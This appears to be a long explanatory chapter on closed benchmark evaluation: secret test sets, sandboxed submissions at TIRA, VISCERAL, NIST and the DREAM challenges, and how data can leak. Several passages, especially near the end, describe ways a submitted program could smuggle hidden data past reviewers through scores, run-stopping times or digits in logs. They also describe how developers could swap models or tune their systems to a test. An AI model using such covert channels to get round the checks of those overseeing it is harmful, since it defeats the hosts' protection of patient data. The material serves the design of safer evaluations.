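Cruz and Aji propose an LLM Olympiad that adds stricter rules to the frozen entries and temporary secrecy described in the first section. The organisers don't reveal even the types of task in advance, and they run all entries under the same conditions. People who write tasks may not enter models in the same round, and different groups choose the tasks, run the tests and write the report.

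Freezing the entries would prevent a developer from choosing among 27 variants by their scores, because no scores would exist yet. The rules would still need to limit each company to one entry, or at least require all its entries to be published. An annual exam also could not replace Arena's main service, a continuous record of which answers visitors prefer when they ask their own questions.

For FrontierMath, the format would have required OpenAI to give up its access or stay out of the contest. Publishing a hash of the sealed problems would not have enforced this, since a hash can't show who has read them. Publishing the problems afterwards would have exposed the errors, but Epoch AI would have needed new problems for every round. A sponsor may be less willing to pay for hundreds of expert problems if it can't use them privately and everyone else receives them after one round.

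Cruz and Aji have not run their Olympiad, but a smaller contest in October 2026 closely resembled it. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in mathematics with known solutions. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers, and the organisers published the problems, answers, referee reports and logs less than two weeks after testing began. The best system solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven. With ten problems, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

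Commercial models usually run on their developer's own computers, so the developer can see the questions during the exam unless special hardware hides them. The developer could also secretly switch to a stronger model. Cruz and Aji therefore propose ranking these entries separately from models the organisers run themselves. Publishing the questions soon after the exam makes copying them less useful, but it doesn't reveal which model answered.

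## TIRA and VISCERAL: running participants' software in a closed machine

An organiser can run participants' software on a computer they can't access, which keeps them from reading the questions or switching programs. Two academic projects built systems for this in the 2010s. TIRA, a web service run by researchers at German universities, has accepted contest software since 2012, mostly for text tasks. VISCERAL, an EU-funded project, did the same for radiology scans on computers rented from Microsoft.

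### One submission through TIRA in 2015

One of TIRA's first users was PAN, a series of contests on text forensics, which deals with questions such as who wrote an anonymous text. Hanbury and colleagues describe how a team's program passed through the system in 2015:

1. TIRA gave the team a virtual machine with Linux or Windows. The team logged in over the internet and installed its program as it would on any other computer.
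2. The team tried out the program on training data, which came with the correct answers.
3. For the test, TIRA copied the whole virtual machine into a closed environment without internet access.
4. The copy, or clone, ran the program on the test data, which were available only in this environment.
5. TIRA copied the program's output and deleted the clone, along with anything the program had saved on its disk.
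6. The organiser's scoring software, on a separate virtual machine, compared the output with the correct answers, and TIRA displayed the scores on a web page.

TIRA ran the program on a clone of the team's machine because the team could log in to the original. There, the program could have saved the test data in a hidden file for the team to collect later. Deleting the clone prevented this, and cutting off the internet stopped the program from sending the data out while it ran. Scoring on a separate machine kept the correct answers out of the program's reach. CAISI lacked this protection when it left a flag in a configuration file that agents could read.

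Data could still leave the machine in a program's output. In the liver contest, a file of 300 yes/no verdicts can hold less than 40 bytes, which is enough for a name and a date of birth. A program whose task is to return text could copy whole passages of the data into its output.

The organiser also held a complete copy of the program and could inspect it, so a company that wanted to keep its code secret had to rely on a legal agreement. If the program crashed on an unusual document, the team couldn't look at the document to find out why.

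### Containers instead of whole machines

In the 2018 version of their paper, Hanbury and colleagues argued that TIRA could handle large contests. By then, more than 100 teams had used it to submit software to CoNLL, a yearly language-processing contest. Individual teams needed up to 190 gigabytes of memory, 18 processors and more than a terabyte of disk space.

TIRA's developers later gave a less favourable account. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the virtual machines required so much manual work from organisers that the system did not spread far beyond PAN and one other series. Rerunning old programs often meant repairing them by hand inside their virtual machines, because slight variations in the data format made them fail. Both accounts can be true, because the hardware could handle large contests even if the organisers'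 staff could not.

The developers therefore rebuilt TIRA around containers. Fröbe, Wiegmann and colleagues describe the new procedure in *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io*. A team packs its program into an image, the file from which a container starts. It can test the image on its own computer with a command that imitates the closed environment, so it can find problems such as a missing library before submitting. It then uploads the image to a storage area that other teams can't see. An entry consists of one image and one start command, and TIRA locks both so that a team can't quietly replace its program later.

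During the test, TIRA's own trusted code alternates with code that runs in a sandbox:

1. Trusted code copies in the test data without the answers.
2. The team's container runs without internet access.
3. Trusted code saves the output and the logs, and only then copies in the correct answers.
4. The scoring program, which is also a container, runs in a second sandbox.
5. Trusted code saves the scores.

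The team's program has therefore finished before the answers arrive. The second sandbox is useful because the scoring program has to open a file that a stranger's program wrote. If a malicious file took control of the scoring program, it would still have no internet connection to send out the answers.

Fixed versions also make it more likely that a program will still run years later. Fröbe and colleagues cite a check of seven search systems that a 2015 challenge had archived four years earlier. One reproduced its results without changes, and two did after repairs. The others failed mainly because outside components had disappeared or operating systems had changed.

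In a trial of the new system, the developers ran 50 search programs on 32 tasks (1,600 runs) in less than a week. *TIREx*, a later poster by Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, used these runs to check whether rankings hold up on other data, which an organiser who has only result files can't do. When one program had beaten another on a 2019 search test, the researchers could reproduce the difference in 88 per cent of cases on the 2020 edition, but in only 31 per cent on a web-search test from 2013.

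Uptake in contests was mixed. Fröbe and colleagues report that 71 of 170 registered teams used the new TIRA in two tasks at SemEval 2023, a series of language-processing contests, and describe all 647 of the teams' runs as software submissions. But the developers' poster on the container version suggests that far fewer teams sent software, listing seven software entries among 41 active teams for a task on the human values behind arguments and 21 among 31 for a task on clickbait. Software entries took one of the top ten places in the first task and nine in the second. Many teams apparently still preferred to submit results instead of software when they could.

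Closed containers are a problem for teams that use a commercial language model, because their program can't contact the model over the internet. The *TIREx* poster offers shared language models inside the system as a substitute. It also gives avoiding contamination as a reason to use TIRA, since developers can't train a model on test data that never leave the host.

TIRA's operators can also check the output before releasing it. *The Archive Query Log* (2023) uses TIRA to give researchers access to search queries and result pages from 25 years of web archives, some of them sensitive. Researchers submit their analysis program as a container, which may run for up to 24 hours. They see the results only after reviewers examine the output and the software in the container. This review should catch a program that prints raw queries, but it takes staff time and requires researchers to let someone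 else inspect their software.

Other groups are still building systems of this kind. *DEEP* (2026) runs containers for contests in machine translation and reading text from images. Its developers wanted to hide the test data more reliably and to measure how much computing power each entry uses, which an organiser can't do when teams run their programs on their own machines.

### Radiology scans in Microsoft's cloud

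VISCERAL organised three kinds of contest on CT and MRI scans. The table combines figures from *VISCERAL* (Hanbury and Müller) and *Cloud-based Evaluation of Anatomical Structure Segmentation and Landmark Detection Algorithms* (Jiménez-del-Toro, Müller and colleagues, 2016).

| Contest | Task | Data | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy (three rounds) | Outline organs, or mark landmarks such as the point where the windpipe divides | 120 scans with 1,295 outlined structures and 1,760 landmarks | Ten teams for organs, three for landmarks |
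| Detection | Find lesions in the brain, lungs, liver, bones and lymph nodes | 100 scans with 1,609 lesions | None |
| Retrieval | Find earlier cases similar to a given one | About 2,000 scans, with terms from the radiology reports | At least two teams |

The detection contest, which most resembles the hypothetical liver contest, received no entries. Hanbury and Müller attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Having to work in the cloud may also have discouraged some teams, but the anatomy contest had the same requirement and attracted ten teams.

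In the first anatomy round, each team signed a usage agreement and received a virtual machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A temporary key let the machine read 28 training scans. The organisers kept another 51 scans for the test. After installing its program, the team handed the machine over to the organisers.

By the third round the procedure was largely automatic. Eggel, Schaer and Müller, in *Using the Cloud as a Platform for Evaluation and Data Preparation*, describe what happened after a team pressed the "Submit VM" button:

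1. A firewall blocked all logins from outside the cloud except the organisers'.
2. The system ran the program on a single test scan. If the expected files didn't appear, it shut down the machine and returned it to the team for repair.
3. If the trial succeeded, the program processed every test scan, and the system moved each output file to separate storage.
4. A scoring program compared the output with the radiologists' outlines, and the team saw its scores on a personal web page.
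5. The system removed the firewall rules.

VISCERAL protected the test scans less well than TIRA did, because it tested the team's own machine instead of a clone. A program could have saved test scans to the disk, and the team could have retrieved them unless the organisers wiped the disk before the team could log in again. A program that deliberately failed the trial run could have given the team one scan straight away. Blocking logins also doesn't stop a program from connecting to the outside itself. Hanbury and Müller mention blocking all outgoing traffic and destroying the machine afterwards as possible safeguards for sensitive data. They report no leak from VISCERAL.

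### Outside the hospital but inside the cloud

Jiménez-del-Toro and colleagues describe the scans as fully anonymised. The project had removed names, serial numbers on implants and any text in the images, and had blurred the patients' faces. But Hanbury and Müller write that nobody could guarantee that the anonymisation tools had caught everything, which is why participants were not allowed to see the test scans. The training scans had been checked more thoroughly. Hanbury and Müller's account is more convincing because it explains why the project hid test scans it had already anonymised.

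The project uploaded the complete collection of scans to Azure, so VISCERAL could promise only that they would stay on the host infrastructure. This protected them less than keeping them in the hospitals would have, but more than sending a copy to every team. The hospitals had to trust Microsoft's security and everyone with an organiser's login. Azure was certified under HIPAA, the US law on health records, but a hospital that had promised its patients never to pass on their scans would still break that promise by uploading them.

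The promise was weaker still for the training scans, which participants could open on their virtual machines. The main safeguard against copying was the signed agreement, which allowed participants to use the data only for non-commercial research in the project's environment.

Containers make it easier to keep data in the hospital. They are much easier to move than virtual machines. Müller, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Report on the Cloud-Based Evaluation Approaches Workshop 2015* that a virtual machine from Azure would not run on Amazon's cloud without reinstallation. The new TIRA can run containers on an organisation's own computers as well as in a cloud.

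### What participants and organisers complained about

Several researchers told VISCERAL's organisers that they would not take part if they couldn't see the data. Hanbury and Müller describe a feeling of "control loss". Researchers usually look at a few images and at their program's first results to spot obvious mistakes, but in VISCERAL they could do this only with the training scans. If a program made a different kind of mistake on the test scans, they might not find out until after the contest, when it was too late to fix.

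Others stayed away because they would have had to reinstall all their software on an unfamiliar machine with a limited choice of operating systems. One potential participant needed a graphics processor, which Azure didn't offer at the time. Some research software, such as MATLAB, has to contact a licence server when it starts, so it may not run in a closed environment. Established groups also worried that a poor result would damage their reputation.

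Müller and colleagues conclude that virtual machines can reduce participation, whereas Hanbury and colleagues saw no decline when CoNLL switched to TIRA. One possible reason is that CoNLL was a well-known contest that had run since 1999, so teams had more reason to put up with the extra work. VISCERAL was new, and many of its potential participants were used to downloading images.

Because everyone who did take part had the same computing power, the organisers could compare the programs' speed as well as their accuracy.

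The organisers had more work than if they had put the data online. When a program crashed or failed on a scan, they helped the team find the error, which Hanbury and Müller say is feasible only with a small number of participants. Supporting both Windows and Linux meant writing many scripts twice. The project also paid for every hour a virtual machine was switched on, and in the first contest several teams left theirs running for weeks without using them. The organisers then began shutting down all machines every Friday evening, unless a team opted out.

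In return, the organisers had working copies of the programs. With the participants' cooperation, they ran the programs on 264 scans that no radiologist had labelled and combined the results into 4,193 organ outlines. The combined outlines were more accurate than those of the best single program, and VISCERAL made them available to other researchers as training data.

A company might have reason to refuse such a request even if nobody reads its code, because its rivals could train their own programs on outlines its product had helped produce. But employees of two companies, Toshiba Medical Visualization Systems and Imorphics, co-authored the results paper, so at least some firms were willing to work with the project.

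### Codabench and Grand Challenge today

Organisers no longer need to build such a system themselves. Codabench, which replaced CodaLab, runs submitted code in a container that the organiser chooses. One program feeds the test data to the entry and another scores the result. An entry can run for up to ten minutes unless the organiser changes the limit. A contest for computer science students received more than 3,000 submissions in 2025, far too many to receive the personal help that VISCERAL gave.

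On Codabench, the organiser can limit submissions per day and in total. To limit leaks, the organiser can also separately hide logs, predictions and detailed scores from participants. Codabench can take every entry that ran successfully in the practice phase and automatically run it on the final test data. If the organiser allows no further submissions, nobody can adjust a program to the final test.

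Grand Challenge, a platform for medical imaging contests, works similarly. In a 2025 contest on analysing videos of trauma care, participants packed their programs into containers, and the platform ran and scored them automatically. T3Challenge's *Code Submissions* allows only two submissions in the test phase "to avoid test set leakage" and counts the last one as the result.

This rule leaves little to gain from luck. Because the last run counts, a team has to decide after seeing its first score whether to give it up for a second attempt. If the team knows roughly what score to expect, its best strategy is to stop when the first score is higher than that and otherwise try again. This strategy gains 0.40 standard errors on average, compared with 0.56 if the team could keep the better of two equally good entries.

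A submission that fails because of a technical mistake, such as a wrong file format, still uses up one of the two attempts. The contest provides sample programs and a container template, so teams can check for such mistakes before they submit.

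## NIST's tests of compiled software: protecting a company's code

NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. Like TIRA, it runs participants' programs on its own computers, but most of its participants are companies whose programs are trade secrets. In the 1:1 test, programs determine whether two photos show the same person, as passport gates do. In the 1:N test, they search for one face in a large database, as police do with mugshots.

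In August 2023, NIST renamed the Face Recognition Vendor Test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. The submission procedures stayed the same, according to NIST's programme page. Participation is free, and companies have a strong reason to take part because many public and private buyers expect or require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

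### What a company hands over

The company sends "binary code only (i.e. no source code)", as Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, put it. The instructions in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) and the answers that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, give to developers describe the steps:

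1. The company signs a participation agreement. It can't enter anonymously.
2. It adapts its software to an interface that NIST has published and compiles it into a library, a file of machine code that another program can call.
3. It runs the library on sample images from NIST and adds the output to the package.
4. It encrypts the package so that only NIST can open it, and signs it digitally. NIST checks the signature against a key fingerprint that the company entered on the agreement.
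5. It puts the package on a web server and sends NIST the link.
6. NIST runs the library on the same sample images. If the output matches the company's, NIST measures the speed, runs the full test and publishes a report.

NIST doesn't need to know how a company's library works to test it. Its test program passes the library a photo, and the library returns a template, a string of bytes that describes the face. The test program later passes back two templates, and the library returns a number for their similarity. The interface specification, *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023), leaves the format of the template entirely to the company.

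A company may submit once every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test data. That allows three submissions a year, compared with 104 under ImageNet's limit. If the test sets were equally large, the square-root rule for the voting attack implies that a year's gain would be about a sixth of that possible under ImageNet's limit. Opening 30 accounts, as Baidu's team did, would also be harder because NIST rejects generic email addresses and requires a signed agreement and a real web presence. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that since October 2026, newcomers to the 1:N test have also had to reach a minimum accuracy in the 1:1 test.

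Companies can't hide a bad result the way developers could on Chatbot Arena. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lets a company withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives its software. Once a test is complete, NIST publishes all the results under the company's name, although the main results pages normally cover only the two latest versions of the company's software.

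### What compiling protects

Compiling removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to variables and functions. A specialist with the right tools can still work out parts of the program, but this takes time.

However, much of a face recognition product's value lies in its trained model, the numbers set by training on millions of photos. Companies usually deliver these numbers in data files alongside the library, so compiling the library doesn't hide them. A company could encrypt the files, but the library has to decrypt them to work, so anyone who has the package also has the key.

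A thief could also use a program without understanding it. NIST forbids licence checks and limits on the number of runs so that it can run the library on as many machines as it likes. A stolen copy would therefore run on other people's machines too. The 2017 specification requires the library to work for at least six months, which seems to allow an expiry date after that.

### What the contract protects

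In the 2021 agreement, NIST promises to protect submissions as business proprietary information, with at least "a reasonable degree of care". It will not pass them to anyone else without the company's written permission. It may use them only for the agreed test and, if errors are found, to rerun earlier tests and resolve them.

The agreement doesn't mention reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form. NIST would probably need permission to do this, because the agreement rules out any use beyond the test, but an explicit ban would leave less room for dispute.

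A company could find these promises hard to enforce. NIST promises confidentiality only as far as federal law allows, and the company agrees not to file any claim related to the test against government agencies, staff or contractors. If an employee leaked the library, the company might get no compensation, although federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

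The terms also differ between NIST's tests. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in Proprietary Fingerprint Template III* (2019) contains the same restriction on use but no promise to keep the software from third parties.

### What isolation protects

Encryption protects the package on its way to NIST, which then has to decrypt it. After that, the isolation mostly protects NIST's photos. The library is not allowed to contact a server, write to a file or read any file that NIST hasn't provided. If NIST detects an attempt to do any of these, it stops all of the company's tests, deletes the reports and may make the violation public.

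None of this stops NIST's staff from copying the library, which they have to do because NIST divides each test among many machines. Neither the agreement nor the specifications describe a technical barrier against making more copies than the test needs. Such a barrier would require hardware that hides a program from the computer's operator, which a later section covers.

### What published results reveal

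Competitors can learn about a company's software from the test reports, even if nobody leaks it. NIST publishes error rates for different groups of people and kinds of image, along with speed, memory use and the sizes of the library, its data files and its templates.

A template of 2,048 bytes, for instance, may well consist of 512 numbers of four bytes each, from which a rival could infer how the company's model represents a face. If a new version is more accurate but twice as large and half as fast, the company has probably switched to a bigger model. If the size and speed haven't changed, the company has more likely improved its training. The file name contains a serial number, so rivals can also see how many versions the company has sent in.

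These clues show a rival what is achievable, but not how to build the product. A NIST researcher told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology, that seeing a competitor do much better could send developers "back to the drawing board". NIST wants this effect. A company that wants to keep even its progress secret can't take part.

### The Total Recall sandbox: secrecy for both sides

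NIST hosts TREC, a yearly series of contests on search technology. In 2015, TREC's Total Recall track tested programs meant to find nearly every relevant document in a collection, as lawyers must when a court orders a company to hand over its files. Each program picked a document, a server immediately labeled it relevant or not, and the program used that label to choose the next one.

Teams could run their programs on their own computers or submit them to a sandbox. According to NIST's *Overview*, the sandbox was meant to keep sensitive test data from participants and to serve as a "black box" that made their software hard to reverse engineer. TREC reserved some collections for teams that used the sandbox.

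The sandbox held two private collections. One consisted of about 400,000 emails, kept by the Library of Virginia, from Tim Kaine's time as the state's governor. The other was MIMIC II, a set of anonymised intensive-care records. Researchers could already access MIMIC II by taking a course and signing an agreement, so a participant might have seen it before.

Little could leak through the results. When the track ran again in 2016, sandbox teams received only summary figures showing how many relevant documents their program had found after a given number of attempts. The promise to participants was weaker, because whoever operates a virtual machine can normally open its disk. The "black box" therefore depended on the operators not looking inside.

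Five of the ten groups in 2015 used the sandbox. All five were academic, and none of the three industrial groups used it. In 2016 only five groups entered the track, two of them industrial, and again neither company used the sandbox. The companies' entries relied on people helping with the search, while the sandbox accepted only fully automatic programs, so this doesn't prove that the companies distrusted it.

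The academic teams had little need for secrecy. NIST's *Runs* includes an entry from TU Wien, a university in Vienna, whose public description explains how the team modified the organisers' sample program. The sandbox therefore tested whether teams would work without seeing the data, but gave little evidence of whether a company would trust it with a product.

### NIST's 2026 programme for AI models

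On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the idea of a closed test to AI models in general. Data providers contribute a dataset that others can't access and a task for it, and in return learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST acts as a neutral third party between the two.

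A hospital could therefore have a company's model tested without seeing the model or showing the company its scans, but both would have to trust NIST. NIST's *FAQs* promises to treat all data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for unclassified material that needs protection. It doesn't explain who at NIST may open a model or whether NIST deletes it after the test. Model providers have reason to ask about both, because compiling a model doesn't hide its trained parameters.

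AITE's public overview also doesn't address companies that want to provide both data and a model. Such a company would have the answers to one of the tests, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. NIST could reduce this problem by naming each dataset's provider next to the scores.

The first three tasks use images. The table combines the task descriptions in NIST's *AITE Overview* with the first scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*.

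| Field | Question for the model | Test items | First score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Does this measurement show one quantum dot (a tiny trap for electrons), two or none? | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 |
| Genomics | Are all the listed variants in this stretch of the genome correct? | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 |
| Public safety | Do these three video frames show an emergency? | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 |

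The scores are for an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025, which did worse than chance on the genome task. Because anyone can download an open-source model, these first results don't show how well NIST protects a private one. In its road map, NIST (2026) planned to accept only a "very limited number" of outside models and tests in the first phase.

The public safety score illustrates how hard it is to check a closed test from outside. In the task's specification, NIST (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency and assumes that 1 per cent of cases are emergencies. The score is then

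miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate,

where 1,980 is 20 × 99. With at most 3,000 test items that aren't emergencies, a single false alarm adds at least 0.66. A score of 0.069 is possible only if the model raised no false alarms at all and missed about 7 per cent of the emergencies. Alternatively, NIST may have used different weights from those it printed, perhaps the same two the other way round. Publishing the two error rates separately would settle the question without revealing any test images.

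### Can outsiders trust a closed program?

*New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply on the 1:N leaderboard in September 2026. Nothing suggests that it cheated. But a competitor who wanted to know how TrueSight achieved its results could not read its code, and could not repeat the test without both TrueSight's compiled library and NIST's photos.

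Hanbury and colleagues expected central evaluation to make research more reproducible, because the programs, data and results all stay in one place. In NIST's tests, the main benefit is to NIST, which can rerun a library and check its own figures. Researchers learn little about why one method beats another. NIST (2020) explained that its report on the 1:N test did not describe how the algorithms work because companies had submitted them as black boxes.

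Closed code also makes some kinds of cheating harder to find. The trick that won the PetFinder contest was discovered because someone worked through the program. To copy that trick, though, a company would first need NIST's test photos, which NIST doesn't give out. NIST also runs each company's two latest versions on new datasets when it obtains them. A library that relied on stored answers would do much worse on photos NIST acquired after receiving it.

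NIST can catch some other tricks by watching what a library does. A library must give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before, and NIST tests for this to prevent libraries from learning from the test photos during the run. Such tests can miss a trick that only a rare input triggers, though a person reading the code can also miss it.

A more serious gap is that the tested software need not be the product on sale. The agreement accepts prototypes, so a company could submit a version that meets NIST's time limits but is too slow or expensive to sell. Chatbot Arena had this problem with Llama 4. A buyer could check by running NIST's sample images through the product and asking the company for the output it sent to NIST. Matching templates and scores would be good evidence that the two versions were the same, provided the company handed over the genuine output.

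Even if the code were published, outsiders could not examine the programs' errors, because the test photos are secret. The face recognition company ROC (2024) complained that nobody outside NIST knows what errors remain in tests where the best programs are nearly perfect. Some of these apparent errors may be due to wrongly labelled photos. ROC suggested that NIST analyse these cases and share the findings with companies, which could expose wrong labels without releasing the whole test set.

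Some contests require winners to publish their code, as the K Prize did for its million-dollar award. Others can then inspect the winning program, reuse it and try it on their own data. The prize money helps to pay for the code, but NIST offers no prize. If NIST required publication, many companies would probably leave, and police forces and border agencies would lose an independent comparison of the products they might buy.

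A closed test on secret photos is more useful to those buyers than an open contest without the main suppliers. It can also expose faults that companies might prefer not to disclose. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that differences in accuracy between demographic groups persisted in the latest 1:1 results. NIST could measure these differences without seeing any source code, but researchers would need access to the models and their training data to find out what causes them.

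## The DREAM challenges: sending algorithms to patient records

The DREAM challenges are a long series of contests on biomedical problems. Their main secret is the patients' records, whereas in NIST's tests it is the company's program. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) reviews five of these contests, all of which sent participants' programs to the data, an approach called model-to-data.

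VISCERAL hid its test scans but let teams open the training scans. Some DREAM contests also hid the training data, so teams had to train their programs on records they could not see. This created a new privacy problem, because a trained program may retain some of the patient records it learned from.

### Breast X-rays that nobody could download

The goal of the Digital Mammography challenge of 2016 and 2017 was to write programs that predict from a breast X-ray whether a woman will be diagnosed with cancer within a year. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 1,100 people in 126 teams took part. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health-care provider, supplied 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women, and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden supplied another 166,578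 for a final check. Neither organization let participants download or view the images.

No program matched the radiologists. Kaiser's radiologists caught 85.9 per cent of the cancers and cleared 90.5 per cent of the healthy women. When the best program was set to catch the same share of cancers, it cleared only 66.3 per cent of the healthy women. Combining the leading programs with the radiologists' verdicts raised that share to 92 per cent, slightly better than the radiologists alone.

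Not being able to see the images made the task harder for participants. The labels showed whether a woman had cancer but not where, and participants couldn't mark the tumours themselves. Teams that had trained on outside images with marked tumours did significantly better.

The organisers also had to provide the computers for training. Ellrott and colleagues report that each team could use up to two weeks of computing in each of four rounds, on servers that cost several dollars an hour. At three dollars an hour, 57 teams using their full allowance would have cost about $230,000. IBM and Amazon donated the computing, so the programs ran on the images in a commercial cloud rather than in a hospital.

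### A container's route through the hospital

The University of Washington kept the records of 1.3 million patients, without names or other direct identifiers, on its own computers. Its contest, held from September 2019 to February 2020, asked participants to predict whether a patient would die within 180 days of their last visit. Participants sent their entries to Synapse, a platform run by Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit organisation in Seattle. *Ensuring patient privacy and accuracy of analytical methods to support evidence-based healthcare* (Bergquist, 2021) and Sage Bionetworks' *NCATS Infrastructure Proposal for the EHR DREAM Challenge* describe how a program passed through the system.

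1. The team wrote its program on its own computers, using synthetic records of invented patients. These had the same format as the real records and used diagnosis and drug codes that occurred more than 100 times in the university's data.
2. It packed the program into a container with one command for training and another for prediction, and uploaded it to Synapse.
3. A cloud computer ran the container on synthetic records. If it failed, the team received the full log and could correct the mistake.
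4. Software behind the university's firewall fetched the container from Synapse, so no participant had to log in.
5. The container trained on real records with its network connection switched off. It could read the records but not change them.
6. The trained program wrote down a probability of death for each test patient. It had no access to the correct answers.
7. The organisers' scoring program compared these predictions with the hospital's and the state's death records and sent the scores to Synapse. The log, the predictions and the trained model stayed at the university.

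Training and testing together could take no more than ten hours, on a machine without graphics processors. These limits kept the load on the hospital's servers manageable but ruled out most deep learning, which the best mammography programs used.

### From three trial models to a pandemic contest

Before the contest, the university tried the system with one graduate student who had no access to the records. The student submitted three simple models, which the university scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who survived had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC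 is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The student built a good model without seeing the patient records. The first model used only age, sex and race and scored 0.693. Adding five common chronic diseases raised the score to 0.861. A third model, which used age, sex, race and the 1,000 most common codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, reached 0.921.

Several attempts had failed because the real records differed from the synthetic ones in column names and data types. Each time, university staff read the log and passed on a filtered error message. Bergquist found this cumbersome, so for the contest the organisers improved the synthetic records and added the technical check in step 3.

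The contest drew 345 registrations and 132 valid submissions from 25 teams. Each team could make three successful submissions in each of three rounds. The organisers based the final ranking on patients who had visited in 2019, some of whose records had accumulated while the contest was running. According to the EHR DREAM Challenge project page, they had planned a stricter version, in which programs would make predictions about patients who were still alive.

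The leader of the earlier rounds had scored 0.979 but fell to tenth place on the newer patients. The winners, a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had given more weight to recent patients and scored 0.947. Overfitting may explain part of the leader's fall, but the records had also changed. In 2018, a code for prostate cancer appeared in the records of 19.5 per cent of patients with a recorded condition, but a year later it appeared in only 1.5 per cent.

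Only 1.3 per cent of the test patients died, so a program could score 0.947 and still raise mostly false alarms. The winner scored about 0.48 on a second measure, roughly the share of flagged patients who died, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, compared with the 0.013 expected from guessing. But some programs relied on signals a doctor would already know about, such as a do-not-resuscitate order.

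In May 2020 the university opened a COVID-19 contest on the same system. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* (Yan, Schaffter and colleagues, 2021) reports 482 registered participants and 601 scored submissions across two questions. For the first, participants predicted which patients would test positive, and the best AUROC was 0.827. For the second, they predicted which patients who tested positive outside hospital would be admitted within 21 days.

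On the second question, one team scored 0.982 in the first four weeks, when the dataset contained only 1,700 patients. After the organisers added new patients, the best score was 0.804. Yan and colleagues consider the early result at high risk of overfitting because the team had submitted repeatedly on a small dataset.

Overfitting of this kind is also a privacy leak, because here the hidden labels recorded which patients had gone into hospital.

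### How much information fits into a score

A hospital can promise that its records will stay, but some data has to leave because participants need a result. The hospital therefore also has to limit its output channels, meaning everything the host returns to participants.

Output channels can be compared by their capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. A score with four decimals has about 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits (2¹³ = 8,192). A one-megabyte log can carry eight million bits.

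The university's 339 million entries on visits, diagnoses, drugs, procedures, observations and measurements come to about 260 per patient. If each entry needs eight bytes for its code, date and value, an average patient's history takes up about 2,100 bytes, or 17,000 bits.

| Output | Capacity in bits | Average patient histories it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a run succeeded or failed | 1 | Far less than one |
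| One score with four decimals | 13 | Far less than one |
| Two such scores for each of the 132 valid submissions | 3,500 | One fifth |
| Predictions with four decimals for all 168,708 final test patients | 2.2 million | 130 |
| One-megabyte log | 8 million | 480 |
| Trained model of 100 megabytes | 800 million | 48,000 |

These figures are upper limits. A program has no access to the correct answers for the test patients, so it can't set its score to exactly 0.8317 to send a message. But it can send one bit quite reliably. Suppose a participant knows three dates on which a neighbour went to the hospital, and the dates in the records are genuine. The program could look for a patient with those visits and check whether the record mentions HIV. If it does, the program makes its normal predictions and scores about 0.9; otherwise, it reverses them all and scores about 0.1.

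This is one reason to limit the number of runs. With nine submissions, a team can ask at least nine such questions, and it could ask more if its program can produce several distinguishable scores. A limit also saves computing time, but like ImageNet's cap, it works only if each team has one account.

Hosts can easily overlook smaller channels through which data can leak. Sage Bionetworks' plan states that only performance scores will leave the university, but it also describes a platform page where participants can see whether a run has failed and when its status last changed. A participant could write a program that stops a ten-hour run at a minute that encodes patient data. With 600 possible minutes, the stopping time would carry about nine bits, almost as much as a score.

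### What the hosts sent back

Logs cause the most trouble because honest participants need them to debug their programs. A program can crash on one unusual record among a million, and the error message that would explain the crash may contain that record.

The organisers of the mammography contest returned logs but, according to Ellrott and colleagues, strictly limited their size and checked them for sensitive data. When a participant named Baddar asked for the full log of a failed scoring run, an organiser replied with a link to it. The run had used an "express lane" for quick trials, where teams could submit as often as they liked. Returning full logs from this lane is harmless if the trial images are cleared for release, but if the images are confidential, a team could extract a little more data with every run.

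Limiting the size of logs gives only limited protection, since even a one-kilobyte log can hold half an average patient history. Reading the logs catches a program that prints records openly but is unlikely to catch one that hides them in ordinary progress reports. For example, a training program might print its current error a thousand times, as "0.48213", "0.48197" and so on. If the last three digits of each number encode part of a message, the log carries about 10,000 bits of hidden data, and a reviewer sees nothing odd. The winners of the PetFinder contest similarly hid answers in what looked like a row identifier.

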